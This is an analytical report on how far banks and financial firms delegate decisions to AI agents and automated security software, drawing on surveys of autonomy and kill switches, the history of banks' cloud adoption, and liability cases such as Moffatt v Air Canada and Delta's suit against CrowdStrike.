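Financial firms have adopted AI agents quickly. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026) draws on 628 organisations, of which 352 were financial firms and the rest were AI vendors and regulators. Of the financial firms, 29 per cent were piloting agents and 23 per cent had gone further. Adoption was higher among fintechs (technology-based financial companies), at 57 per cent, than among traditional institutions, at 45 per cent.

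Those figures measure adoption, and they count an agent that summarises documents the same as one that moves money. The Cambridge survey is more informative about attitudes, with 55 per cent of financial firms naming loss of human oversight among the main risks. Traditional institutions were more concerned about it than regulators were, which is some evidence that banks keep people involved not only because regulators insist.

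British regulators have asked more directly how much authority firms give AI. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of 118 firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers and markets. Of the firms' AI uses, 55 per cent involved some automated decision-making. Of those, 24 per cent were semi-autonomous, with people overseeing critical or ambiguous decisions. Only 2 per cent of all uses were fully autonomous.

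The two regulators published their next survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey, which included detailed questions about agents. Of those 105, 80 per cent had deployed agents.

| What the agents do | Share of the 105 firms |
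|---|---|
| Support people's decisions | 80% |
| Carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with some autonomy, but need human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and carry out actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

The last row, about two firms, attracted the most attention. It matches the 2 per cent from 2024, but that figure counted uses of AI rather than firms, so the match doesn't show that nothing changed in two years.

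The 46 per cent figure is more informative about delegation, because it means that nearly half of these firms have delegated something to an AI agent. A reactor's trip system would belong in the same row. The figure doesn't show how much the firms have delegated, because their rules might let an agent do as little as restart a failed program or as much as disconnect a server.

Firms were much more reluctant to delegate sensitive actions. No more than 9 per cent expected to have agents executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes within a year. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网财经, cites the *Financial Times* in reporting that JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. This presumably refers to newer AI, since conventional algorithms have placed orders without human approval for years. Starting a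 payment is also very different from stopping one, and a bank that might never let an agent send money already lets software decline thousands of card payments a day.

The British survey was voluntary (Whittaker, *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services*, 2026), and its results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector (Legal 500, *AI In Financial Services*, 2026). AI use is also very uneven among those firms. Ten respondents had 43 per cent of all the reported AI systems and 62 per cent of those that mattered most to their firms (Lewis Silkin, *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey*, 2026). Any result given as a percentage of firms counts each of those ten the same as a small lender.

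Other surveys produced very different numbers. In June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit body, found that 62 per cent of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93 per cent of those gave the agents autonomy, according to CIO Dive. That is about 58 per cent of all the firms, against 2 per cent in Britain. Different samples could explain some of the gap, but the British figure covers only *broad* autonomy, with little human involvement as the agent works. An agent that files documents without asking might count as autonomous in one survey and not in the other.

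香港01's *代理型AI席捲金融業！* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large institutions and found that six (30 per cent) used agents and another five (25 per cent) were piloting them. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) surveyed 1,754 business and government leaders and found that 41 per cent of organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, and 21 per cent let them initiate financial transactions. EY advises companies on AI, and its respondents were senior leaders, whom Darktrace suspects of overestimating autonomy.

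### How many banks lack a kill switch

Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance software and services to banks, asked 230 US banking professionals in which area of AI risk their bank was *least prepared*. Of these, 34 per cent named kill-switch protocols and 38 per cent named reporting AI failures to regulators, which together make 72 per cent. Wolters Kluwer did not ask whether the banks had kill switches, so the survey does not show that most have none, which is what the headline of American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* suggests.

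The share of banks without a kill switch could be higher or lower than 34 per cent, because respondents ranked it relative to their other controls. A bank that tests its kill switch every month could still rank it last if its other controls were stronger, while a bank with no kill switch could consider its failure reporting even worse. The respondents were also individual bankers, so a large bank may have contributed several answers.

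A survey of 300 banking leaders in 31 countries by FT Longitude, SAS and Microsoft found that 42 per cent of the banks lacked defined kill switches for AI models that cross preset boundaries, according to IT-Online's *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (2026). SAS and Microsoft both sell AI software, and SAS in particular benefits if banks worry about controlling it. In EY's survey, which was not confined to banks, 65 per cent of organisations said they could immediately halt an agent or revoke its access. These figures suggest that a large minority of firms have no dependable way to stop their AI, though neither survey tested whether the switches work.

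Firms also need to know when and how to use the switch. Sultan Meghji, a former chief innovation officer at the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, told American Banker that most institutions have not defined what abnormal behaviour by their AI would look like, so nobody would know when to stop it. Only 19 per cent of the banks in the FT Longitude survey monitored their models' behaviour for drift in real time. In 2012, Knight Capital's staff had no procedure for disconnecting their router.

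Meghji also warned that switching off AI in the middle of processing payments can itself cause an incident if nothing is ready to replace it. He recommends a series of steps: slowing the system down, restricting it, requiring human approval and, finally, stopping it completely. Sumeet Chabria, a consultant and former Bank of America technology executive, says banks should rehearse who may stop the system, what triggers the decision and what takes over. A yes-or-no question about kill switches does not show whether a firm has made these preparations.

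### What human review costs

In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, published in The Business Times, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB wrote that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI providers charge for, made up 20 to 25 per cent. Pan credits the consultancy McKinsey but does not name the report, the bank or the tasks that count as oversight, so the figure is best treated as a second-hand report about one agent.

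Oversight can make up a high share of costs because the AI is cheap. Suppose a conversation costs 10 cents, with 7.3 cents going to oversight, 2.2 to tokens and 0.5 to other items. If the price of tokens halves, oversight rises from 73 to 82 per cent of the total, even though the amount of reviewing hasn't changed.

The bank cares about the cost of each error that reviewers catch. Review costs 7.3 cents a conversation, so if reviewers catch one error in every 1,000 conversations, each costs $73 to find. That would be worth paying if the typical error were a promise to refund $5,000, but not if it were a wrong branch address. Pan similarly argues that banks need evidence of where reviewers catch serious problems and where review only adds delay.

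Security leaders surveyed by Torq reported spending 8.6 hours a week on AI oversight, which is more than a fifth of a 40-hour week if one person does it all. But nine in ten said AI had improved their workload, so the oversight presumably took less time than the AI saved.

Neither figure applies directly to containment. A customer-service agent handles a stream of small requests, while a bank may have to decide whether to disconnect a payment server only a few times a year. Paying an analyst for those few hours costs very little. Keeping someone on call every night costs more, but the bank would probably need that person anyway to investigate and reconnect the server.

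### What stated reasons explain

Firms most often attribute their caution to mistakes and a lack of transparency. In EY's survey, 55 per cent named the reliability or judgement of agents among their top three barriers to deployment. Among Darktrace's respondents, 74 per cent were limiting AI's autonomy until its outputs became easier to explain. Torq's respondents most often said that full transparency into AI decisions would build their confidence, at 46 per cent.

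What firms delegate is consistent with worry about mistakes. They give agents internal tasks, where errors usually do little damage, and withhold trades and payments, where errors can be expensive. Firms that compared expected costs would make roughly the same choices.

Explainability is less convincing as a general reason for withholding autonomy. In Darktrace's own survey, 89 per cent said they already had good visibility into the reasoning behind AI outputs. At least 63 per cent must therefore have said this while also holding back autonomy until explanations improved. They may want a higher standard of explanation before letting AI act than before taking its advice. But 63 per cent of the bankers in the FT Longitude survey would use a model with little or no transparency if it outperformed one they could explain. Banks also rely on complicated fraud models to decline card payments, so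 they evidently tolerate some opaque decisions.

Banks gave other reasons in private meetings with their supervisor. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) describes three discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025. The firms mostly supported the existing rules, and most saw no need yet for detailed new ones about AI. They said their risk departments, which check the business units' work, were cautious and could delay deployment. Possible causes were a shortage of people who understand AI and a wish to prove compliance thoroughly. Participants disagreed about whether this much caution was desirable or inevitable. Some also doubted that firms could keep validating models by understanding their inner workings as the models became more complex, and wanted more emphasis on testing and monitoring results.

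This supports the idea that the burden of proof slows adoption even when the rules permit a system. But firms talking to their own supervisor had reason to be polite about its rules, and they were discussing AI in general, so the summary can't show whether this burden is the main obstacle to automatic containment.

Surveys are least reliable at detecting motives that respondents would rather not admit. Fear of blame is not among the top five concerns in Torq's survey, but a manager who blocks automatic isolation out of fear of blame could truthfully tick "false positives". Missed threats ranked above false positives, which is mild evidence against the theory that managers worry mainly about visible mistakes. Comparing banks that use the same detector but treat false stops differently would give better evidence. If managers who face no penalty for a justified mistake grant the software more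 authority than managers who are penalized for one, blame is probably part of the reason.

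## The adoption of cloud computing by banks as a historical comparison

Banks once gave similar reasons for avoiding cloud computing, which means renting computing capacity from another company. They worried about security, what supervisors would accept, and relying on an outside provider. Amazon started renting out servers in 2006, but by 2020 UK banks had moved less than a tenth of their infrastructure to the public cloud, which many customers share. By the end of 2023, nearly all of the euro area's largest banks used the cloud for critical functions. Adoption is now far enough along to check which of these worries delayed it.

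### What the adoption figures count

Cloud services differ in how much the provider runs. With software as a service, the provider runs a finished application, such as email, and the bank mainly manages its data and users. With infrastructure as a service, the bank rents servers and storage and installs its own programs. Platform as a service falls in between and gives the bank tools for building software. A bank can say it uses the cloud whether it rents only its email or runs its customers' accounts on rented servers.

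The figures below come from several surveys and one supervisory register. Pinsent Masons' *Cloud use charted in UK financial services survey* reports the survey results that the Bank of England discussed in *How reliant are banks and insurers on cloud outsourcing?* (2020). The infrastructure figure is from EY's *UK banks have less than 10% of business infrastructure currently migrated* (2020), and Euronews (2021) reported a poll sponsored by Google Cloud. The other 2021 figures are from surveys by the American Bankers Association and the consultancy Accenture, both cited in the U.S. Treasury's *The Financial Services Sector's Adoption of Cloud Services*. The last row is from the ECB's *Outsourcing trends in the banking sector* (2025).

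| Date | Firms covered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | 30 largest UK banks | Cloud applications of any kind | Nearly 2,000 in total |
| November 2020 | UK banks | Business infrastructure moved to the public cloud | Under 10% |
| June 2021 | US banks | Banks with anything at all in the cloud | Over 90% |
| June 2021 | US banks | Banks that call their cloud use mature | 5% |
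| August 2021 | Financial firms in nine markets | Leaders whose firms use the cloud in their primary computing | 83% |
| 2021 | Banks, including North American ones | Average share of computing work done in the cloud | 8% |
| 2021 | North American banks | Banks that had moved core services at least partly | 24% |
| End of 2023 | Largest euro-area banks | Banks with cloud contracts for critical functions | Nearly all |

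In 2021, the same survey could support an estimate of cloud adoption of 5 per cent or of more than 90 per cent. The 83 per cent figure includes any firm that uses the cloud for any part of its primary computing, so it does not show how much of that computing runs in the cloud.

No single measure covers the whole period, so the growth is hard to state exactly, but the later figures describe more important work. According to Arthur Cox's *A Practitioner’s Guide to IT Outsourcing*, more than 51 per cent of large euro-area banks' cloud contracts support critical or important functions. These banks spent an average of about €57 million each on cloud services, 13.5 per cent more than a year earlier. In early 2023, however, many US clearing houses and exchanges still kept core work such as clearing and settlement in their own data centres.

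### Six obstacles

Supervisors can visit a bank's own data centre, but a cloud provider's building holds many customers' data and admits few visitors. *ECB monitoring banks’ move to the cloud* (The Star, 2017) quotes François-Louis Michaud, an official at the European Central Bank (ECB), as saying of outsourced work that "neither we nor banks can always easily monitor those activities". Banks responded by negotiating the right for themselves, their auditors and their supervisors to inspect the provider. Providers complained that repeated visits added little security, so some banks now share the work in pooled audits. Banks also read certifications by independent auditors. One type of the common SOC 2 report covers a provider's controls at a single moment, and the other covers how they worked over a period. Banks told the U.S. Treasury that these reports were helpful but not sufficient for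 judging particular services.

Data location was a problem because some countries require firms to store data locally, and supervisors may fear losing access to data held abroad. Large providers now have data centres in many regions and let customers choose among them. But China's rules essentially prohibit using US-based cloud services, and some global banks consider it practically impossible to adopt the cloud consistently across countries.

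Security was the most common worry in EY's 2020 survey, where 87 per cent of UK banks named it among the top risks. By 2023, the institutions that the U.S. Treasury interviewed generally thought the public cloud was at least as secure as their own systems. Contracts now usually divide security work under a "shared responsibility" model. On rented servers, for example, the provider secures the buildings and hardware, while the bank secures its operating systems and applications. A bank can also encrypt its data and keep the keys itself, so that the provider's staff cannot read it. But programs usually have to decrypt data to use it, so encryption may not stop an intruder who takes over a program with permission to read the data.

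Old software was a harder problem. In 2018 the EBA, which coordinates bank supervision across the EU, warned that moving complex older systems to the cloud could itself cause failures, according to Insurance Business' *Banks warned that cloud usage could present systemic risk to financial system*. Some US housing finance firms could move few applications unchanged and had to rework the rest extensively. Many banks therefore moved less critical applications first. Others had little choice, because their suppliers stopped selling software that ran in a bank's own data centre.

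A bank also has to be able to leave a provider, and adoption grew even though nobody had solved this problem. One early adopter received a draft contract that let the provider end the service without notice, and had to negotiate a notice period. Banks can make leaving easier by using open-source software and avoiding features that only one provider offers, but most exit plans still assume the move would take months or years. The ECB classed 82 per cent of the critical functions that large banks outsource, in the cloud or otherwise, as difficult or impossible to move to another supplier. Banks would struggle to bring 95 per cent of those back in-house.

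Cloud computing skills remain scarce. Every institution that the U.S. Treasury interviewed had to retrain or hire staff, and expertise in one provider's systems does not fully transfer to another's. Starting with less critical work gave staff time to learn. Small banks often rely on consultants instead, and may not notice a consultant's mistake until it causes harm.

### Guidance for banks

Banks and cloud providers told Britain's Financial Conduct Authority that they were unsure how its outsourcing rules applied to the cloud, according to the FCA's *Guidance for firms outsourcing to the ‘cloud’ and other third-party IT services* (2016). The guidance confirmed that firms could comply while using even the public cloud, as Herbert Smith Freehills' *Blue sky thinking* noted at the time. It did not relax any rule, and the Regulatory Policy Committee's official review, *Guidance for firms outsourcing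 to the ‘cloud’* (2017), described it as non-binding clarification of firms' existing duties.

The EBA followed in December 2017 with recommendations that banks judge how important each outsourced activity was, inform supervisors about the important ones, secure rights of access and audit, consider where their data would be, and plan how they would end the arrangement. In February 2019 the EBA incorporated these into guidelines on all outsourcing, which replaced the FCA's guidance for banks.

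US regulators are generally neutral about which technology a bank uses, provided the bank manages the risk. The US Treasury's February 2023 report therefore imposed no new requirements, but it identified problems such as scarce skills, weak bargaining power and too little information from providers. Three months later, the department launched a steering group of officials and industry executives to work on these problems (*U.S. Department of the Treasury Kicks Off Public-Private Executive Steering Group*, 2023).

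### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 a former Amazon employee stole data on about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank that was moving all its systems to Amazon's cloud. The bank had misconfigured a firewall, and the intruder used it to request temporary credentials from an internal Amazon service. Those credentials gave access to far more stored data than the firewall needed. Capital One had encrypted the data, but the same access allowed the intruder to decrypt it. The bank found out in July, after an outsider emailed it.

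Amazon's infrastructure had worked as designed. The mistake was in a part of the system that the bank was responsible for under the shared-responsibility model. Such mistakes were common. Prosecutors said the intruder had scanned Amazon's customers for them, and the U.S. Treasury counts 30 similar misconfigurations that the intruder could exploit.

A US bank regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, fined Capital One $80 million in 2020 for failing to assess the risks properly before it moved to the cloud. Capital One nevertheless closed its last data centre that year. Other banks do not seem to have retreated from the cloud either. Computer Weekly quotes the Bank of England's finding in July 2021 that financial institutions had accelerated their cloud plans since the start of 2020. The pandemic had made online services more valuable by then, which could have hidden a modest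 slowdown caused by Capital One's data breach.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

The next major test involved the provider's own automation. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia Region* traces the outage to software that updates the addresses computers use to find DynamoDB, a widely used database service. Several copies of the update program run independently so that updates can continue if one fails. Late on 19 October, one copy fell far behind and overwrote a new list of addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as out of date, which left DynamoDB with no addresses. The automation could not repair this, and engineers needed more than two and a half hours to restore the addresses by hand.

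By then the failure had spread to the system that manages Amazon's physical servers. Servers already in use kept running, but customers could not reliably start new ones, and engineers had no established recovery procedure. New servers sometimes failed automatic health checks because their network settings had not yet arrived. The checks removed healthy equipment from service, which left some applications with too little capacity. At 9:36 a.m. Pacific time, engineers turned off the automatic failover that was removing the equipment, and it returned to service.

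The incident lasted about 14 and a half hours. It began at breakfast time in Britain, where Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland needed several hours to restore their services, according to the IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure*. In Australia, it affected ANZ customers on and off for much of the day, Retail Banker International reported.

AWS disabled the address software worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer, which spreads traffic across servers, can remove when health checks fail.

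It is less clear whether banks slowed their adoption of cloud computing, since the ECB's figures end in 2023. Banks would have struggled to leave quickly because leaving a provider takes a long time, and older infrastructure was not obviously safer. Its failures had disrupted payments at Barclays, HSBC and other UK banks earlier in 2025, according to Retail Banker International. The outage had a more visible effect on politicians than on banks.

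### Overseeing the providers

No single bank can make Amazon redesign its software, which limits what guidance addressed to banks can achieve. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, therefore covers some suppliers directly. Financial firms must keep registers of their technology contracts. European authorities used these registers to assess each provider's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they named 19 critical providers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among them, along with data centre operators and telecommunications companies. An overseer can inspect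 a critical provider's premises even outside the EU, issue recommendations, and impose penalties if the provider refuses access or information.

Britain was slower to use similar powers. A Bank of England committee had monitored the risk from cloud providers since 2018 and called for more direct oversight in 2021, as HM Treasury's *Approach to Designating Critical Third Parties* (2024) recounts. Parliament passed the necessary law in 2023, and the regime came into force in January 2025. When Amazon's cloud failed that October, the government had not yet designated any companies. Members of Parliament wrote the same day to ask why, according to Vixio's *MPs Press UK Treasury On Delays To Critical Third Parties Regime*.

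The first designations took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. These companies must now test their resilience, assess themselves regularly and report major incidents, according to Verdict. HM Treasury's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* says that oversight covers only their systemic services to finance, and that financial firms remain responsible for the risks from their suppliers. From 18 March 2027, the FCA will apply new rules on how firms notify it of important supplier arrangements.

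Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the Critical Third Parties regime* (2026) reports that Parliament's Treasury Committee has said the government may need to designate specific AI firms under the regime as their use in finance grows.

### Why banks took so long

Firms often cited regulation as the reason for slow adoption. In EY's survey, 67 per cent of UK banks named regulatory risk among the main risks holding back adoption. Tech Monitor cites an earlier survey in which 43 per cent of UK financial firms called complex regulatory requirements the key barrier. But if uncertainty about the rules had been the main problem, adoption should have risen quickly after the FCA clarified them in 2016. More than four years later, UK banks had moved less than a tenth of their infrastructure to the cloud. Banks plan such moves over three to five years, so the slow pace weakens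 the regulatory explanation but does not rule it out.

Comparing countries strengthens the case that regulation affected cloud adoption. Global insurers told the U.S. Treasury that they were generally further ahead in adopting cloud services in their US operations, partly because of differences in regulation. Strict rules could also help adoption, since some US firms believed European requirements made it easier for European firms to obtain audit rights from cloud providers.

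Comparing firms in one country points to other causes. In the Bank of England's survey, the largest UK banks averaged about 67 cloud applications each and the largest insurers fewer than four, although the Bank supervises both. It warned that this gap might be exaggerated. Some new banks started entirely in the cloud under much the same rules as their older competitors. They had no old systems to move, which makes legacy technology a strong explanation for the difference. Capital One's example suggests that old systems delay a move but don't prevent it.

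Running costs were mostly a reason for banks to move to the cloud sooner. EY, which advises companies on cloud projects, estimated that the public cloud could cut a bank's IT bill by about 30 per cent. The initial cost of rewriting software may have outweighed these savings for years, but that cost was largely another effect of banks' legacy systems.

Caution best explains why banks accelerated their cloud plans in 2020. Their old systems did not improve that year and the rules barely changed, but the pandemic made the cloud more useful. Banks could presumably have moved faster before and had not thought it worthwhile. The order in which systems moved to the cloud also suggests caution, since it depended heavily on how much harm a failure would do. Clearing houses and exchanges, some of which must restore critical systems within two hours, were among the slowest to move core work. Some investment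 firms said they were waiting to see how the technology developed.

These comparisons are rough because the firms and countries differ in many ways at once. Legacy systems and caution seem to explain most of the differences between firms, and regulation seems to explain some of the differences between countries.

### How far the comparison holds

When a bank moves its payment server to Amazon's data centre, its own analyst can still decide whether to isolate the server. Widespread use of the cloud is therefore weak evidence that banks will delegate that decision to software.

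A bank that uses the cloud has already delegated some control, because the provider's software reroutes traffic and removes failed machines without asking each customer. Banks seem to have accepted this as part of the service, perhaps because the provider does it for everyone and no manager at the bank has to authorise each type of action. They might accept automatic containment more readily if it also came as part of a provider's service, although they would still be responsible for the results.

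Delegating control to security software should be easier than moving to the cloud in one respect, because it is easier to reverse. A bank that still has analysts to take over can withdraw the software's authority by changing a setting, whereas leaving a cloud provider can take years. But the cloud was easier to test, and its benefits were easier to see. A bank can run an application on its own servers and in the cloud for a month, compare the results every day, and later count the money saved. Real attacks are too rare for such a comparison, and containing one successfully produces no visible saving. Banks could therefore take longer to delegate control than they took to move to the cloud.

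Starting with less critical systems, as banks did with the cloud, is sensible but needs some care. Staff who moved email to the cloud learned skills they could reuse on more important applications, but a year of correctly isolating laptops gives much less evidence that software can recognise a compromised payment server. Pooled audits may transfer better. Banks that buy the same detector could jointly test how often it raises false alarms, which would let them share the cost of testing and give them more bargaining power over a secretive vendor.

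Of the risks banks faced in adopting cloud computing, dependence on a few suppliers applies most directly to automated systems, as CrowdStrike's faulty update showed. Half of what large euro-area banks spend on outsourcing critical functions goes to 30 external providers. Suppose 20 banks each have a 1 per cent chance per year that their security software wrongly stops payments. If they use unrelated products, the chance that this happens to five or more of them in the same year is about one in 700,000. If they all use one product and its faults affect every customer together, there is a 1 per cent chance each year that all 20 stop at once. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year in both cases, and each bank's own risk is still 1 per cent, so a bank that considers only its own risk has no reason to choose a less popular product.

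Using two suppliers has not solved this problem in the cloud. No institution the U.S. Treasury interviewed could run its core operations on several public clouds at once, and most thought trying would add more risk than it removed. The department also could not fully assess the danger to the sector, because banks and regulators had no common definition of a critical cloud service. DORA's registers help by recording which firms use which suppliers. For automatic containment, supervisors would also need to know which suppliers' software can stop a bank's systems without staff approval.

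## Liability law: who answers for an automated action or a failure to act

A bank cannot avoid liability by blaming security software that stops payments by mistake, and it may recover little from the vendor. Courts have decided few cases in which software acted entirely alone, so most of the relevant law comes from older rules on contracts, negligence and defective products. Isolating a healthy payment server leads to different claims from failing to isolate an infected one.

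### Who can claim, and what they must prove

| Basis | Who acts against whom | What they must prove | Wrongful stop | Missed stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | A customer against the bank, or the bank against its supplier | A broken promise that caused the loss | The bank pays wages late | A supplier fails to provide the monitoring it promised |
| Negligence | An injured party against a firm that owed it a duty of care | Carelessness that caused the loss | A bank never tested its detector for false alarms | A bank ignored its detector's alerts |
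| Product liability | An injured person against the manufacturer | A defect that caused injury or damage, even if nobody was careless | Software shuts off a medical device | A missing security update lets an attacker shut it off |
| Regulatory duty | A supervisor against a firm or manager | A broken rule, even if no customer lost money | Weak controls lead to an outage | No limit stops a faulty trading system |

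Contract law is usually the main way for a bank's customers to recover losses, because courts in many countries rarely award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. One exception covers people who reasonably rely on careless information, and it was the basis for the best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot.

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot said travellers could apply up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, but the airline did not accept applications after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal said the airline had in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable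 care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages.

The British Columbia small-claims ruling against Air Canada does not bind other courts, and the airline's chatbot only gave information. But the same reasoning should apply at least as strongly to software that a bank has authorised to disconnect its own servers. Air Canada lost because it was careless, so a firm that could show thorough testing might have a better defence against a similar claim.

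### Stopping a payment by mistake

A bank's duty to pay is strict, so the customer doesn't have to show that the bank was careless. In *Philipp v Barclays*, summarised in UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must promptly carry out a customer's clear instruction if the account is in credit. Any refusal is a breach of contract unless the bank and the customer have agreed otherwise.

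A bank's suspicion of money laundering can excuse a delay in making a payment. In *Shah & Anor v HSBC Private Bank (UK) Ltd* (2012), the High Court of Justice considered four transfers that HSBC's London private bank held between September 2006 and March 2007 while it sought permission from the authorities. One was for $7,282.50, which Jayesh Shah owed to a former employee in Zimbabwe. When the money did not arrive, the employee reported Shah to the police. Shah alleged that the Zimbabwean authorities then froze and seized investments, causing losses of more than $300 million.

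HSBC did not dispute that the money was legitimate. But bank staff can go to prison for up to five years for failing to report suspected money laundering, and the court held that the bank's contract contained an implied right to wait for permission. Macfarlanes' *Suspicious minds* (2012) reports that the court dismissed the claim. The case shows that the size of a payment can be a poor predictor of the harm from holding it.

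The case also shows a difficulty in automating such holds. The court treated the suspicion of the officer who reported to the authorities as the bank's own, and found that this officer had formed an independent suspicion each time. The officer had to think there was a more than fanciful possibility of money laundering, and a vague unease would not have been enough. The judge did not need to decide whether a high score from software would suffice, so a bank that held payments on a score alone would be taking a legal risk.

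UK rules let banks hold a transfer for longer than usual when they suspect fraud, but require them to cover any interest or charges the customer incurs because of the delay. A customer who loses a house purchase may find the rest of the loss much harder to recover.

Neither rule would help a bank that isolated its payment server by mistake, because the bank would have no suspicion about the customers whose payments it delayed. UK payment law excuses late payment in abnormal and unforeseeable circumstances beyond the bank's control, but a false alarm from the bank's own software would probably not qualify.

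### Letting harm through

The Philipp case concerned a bank's failure to stop a customer's payments. In 2018 fraudsters tricked Fiona Philipp and her husband into sending £700,000 to accounts in the United Arab Emirates. Philipp argued that Barclays should have refused the payments if it had reasonable grounds to believe that criminals were deceiving her. The court disagreed, because she had authorised the payments and confirmed them by telephone. It left open a narrower claim that Barclays had been too slow to try to recall the money once it knew of the fraud.

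A bank must not pay, however, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone acting for the customer, such as a company director, is stealing from the customer. Foot Anstey's *Case Law Update* cites Singularis, where a bank breached its duty by carrying out the fraudulent instructions of a company's sole shareholder.

The Supreme Court considered it Parliament's job to decide whether banks should reimburse deceived customers, and Parliament had just legislated for this. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to reimburse most victims of this type of fraud for up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks splitting the cost equally. The scheme excludes international payments, so it would not have helped Philipp.

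A US case shows how liability can depend on whether a person has read a warning. Studco, a metal fabricator, received fake emails about a supplier's new bank details and sent more than $550,000 to a credit union account chosen by a fraudster. The credit union's software generated a warning that the supplier's name did not match the account holder's, but it generated hundreds or thousands of such warnings every day, and nobody read them. *Fourth Circuit Limits Beneficiary Bank Liability in BEC Schemes, Requires Actual Knowledge* (Hardy, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) reports that the appeals court held the credit union not liable because no individual employee actually knew of the mismatch. The court wanted banks to be able to process payments automatically by account number.

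This creates an odd incentive to ignore the warnings, because a credit union that pays someone to read them may acquire the knowledge that makes it liable. The ruling interprets one provision of US commercial law, though, and Hardy and colleagues note that some courts have reached different results in fraud cases. One judge also thought the evidence suggested that the credit union might have learned of the mismatch before the last two transfers.

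The SEC (2013) brought its first case under the Market Access Rule against Knight Capital, whose router had flooded the market with unwanted orders in 2012. It treated 97 warning emails that the firm had ignored as a missed opportunity to prevent the trading. The rule requires controls that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks, as a note on Mondaq explains, so the SEC could base its case on the missing controls without proving that anyone intended harm or that a customer lost money.

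Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant. The penalty was less than 3 per cent of the $460 million it had lost on the trades, so the loss was a much stronger reason than the fine to install a limit. A fine matters more when other people bear most of the harm, as in the Capita breach.

### Recovering the loss from a supplier

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights after CrowdStrike's faulty update in July 2024. It put its losses at about $500 million and sued the security company in Georgia. In May 2025 a state judge let most of the case proceed, including a claim of gross negligence, according to Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025). The judge did not decide whether Delta's allegations were true.

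Gross negligence matters because the contract limits CrowdStrike's liability to "single-digit millions" of dollars, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. That would be less than 2 per cent of Delta's claimed loss. To override the limit, Delta has to prove gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which means showing something closer to recklessness than to ordinary carelessness.

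Georgia also has an economic loss rule, which generally prevents a party to a contract from recovering purely financial losses through a negligence claim. In Fox 5 Atlanta's *Delta allowed to proceed with lawsuit against CrowdStrike over outage*, CrowdStrike says the gross negligence claim survived only because Delta alleged a special "confidential relationship" between the companies, which courts rarely recognise in ordinary business deals. Delta had withdrawn its product liability claim before the ruling, according to CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta’s Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike*, and the judge narrowed its fraud claim.

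Plaintiffs outside the contract have had less success in court. Reuters' *CrowdStrike Defeats Lawsuit Over Major Outage* (2026) reports that a federal judge dismissed a claim by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026 because they had not plausibly shown an intent to defraud, though they could try to amend it. In June 2025, the same judge dismissed a suit by delayed passengers because a federal law deregulating airlines overrode their claims, and the passengers appealed. Delta's case was still pending in January 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*.

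Suppliers want to cap their liability because one faulty update can disrupt many customers at once. A company that accepted unlimited liability for all their lost business might have to charge far more or stop selling the product. But a cap leaves most of the cost of a faulty update with customers, who had no way to test the update first. It also weakens the supplier's incentive to prevent faults, though the risk to its reputation makes up for some of that. CrowdStrike's shares fell 32 per cent in the 11 days after the outage.

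### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI systems and cloud services, as a product for which the manufacturer is liable even when not at fault. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and the directive covers products that reach the market from that date.

Under the directive, software can be defective because it does something dangerous or because it fails to provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that the manufacturer stays responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the product, which includes being able to send updates. The manufacturer can therefore be liable for a faulty update or for failing to supply a necessary security update. Its liability is not reduced if an attacker exploits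 the weakness.

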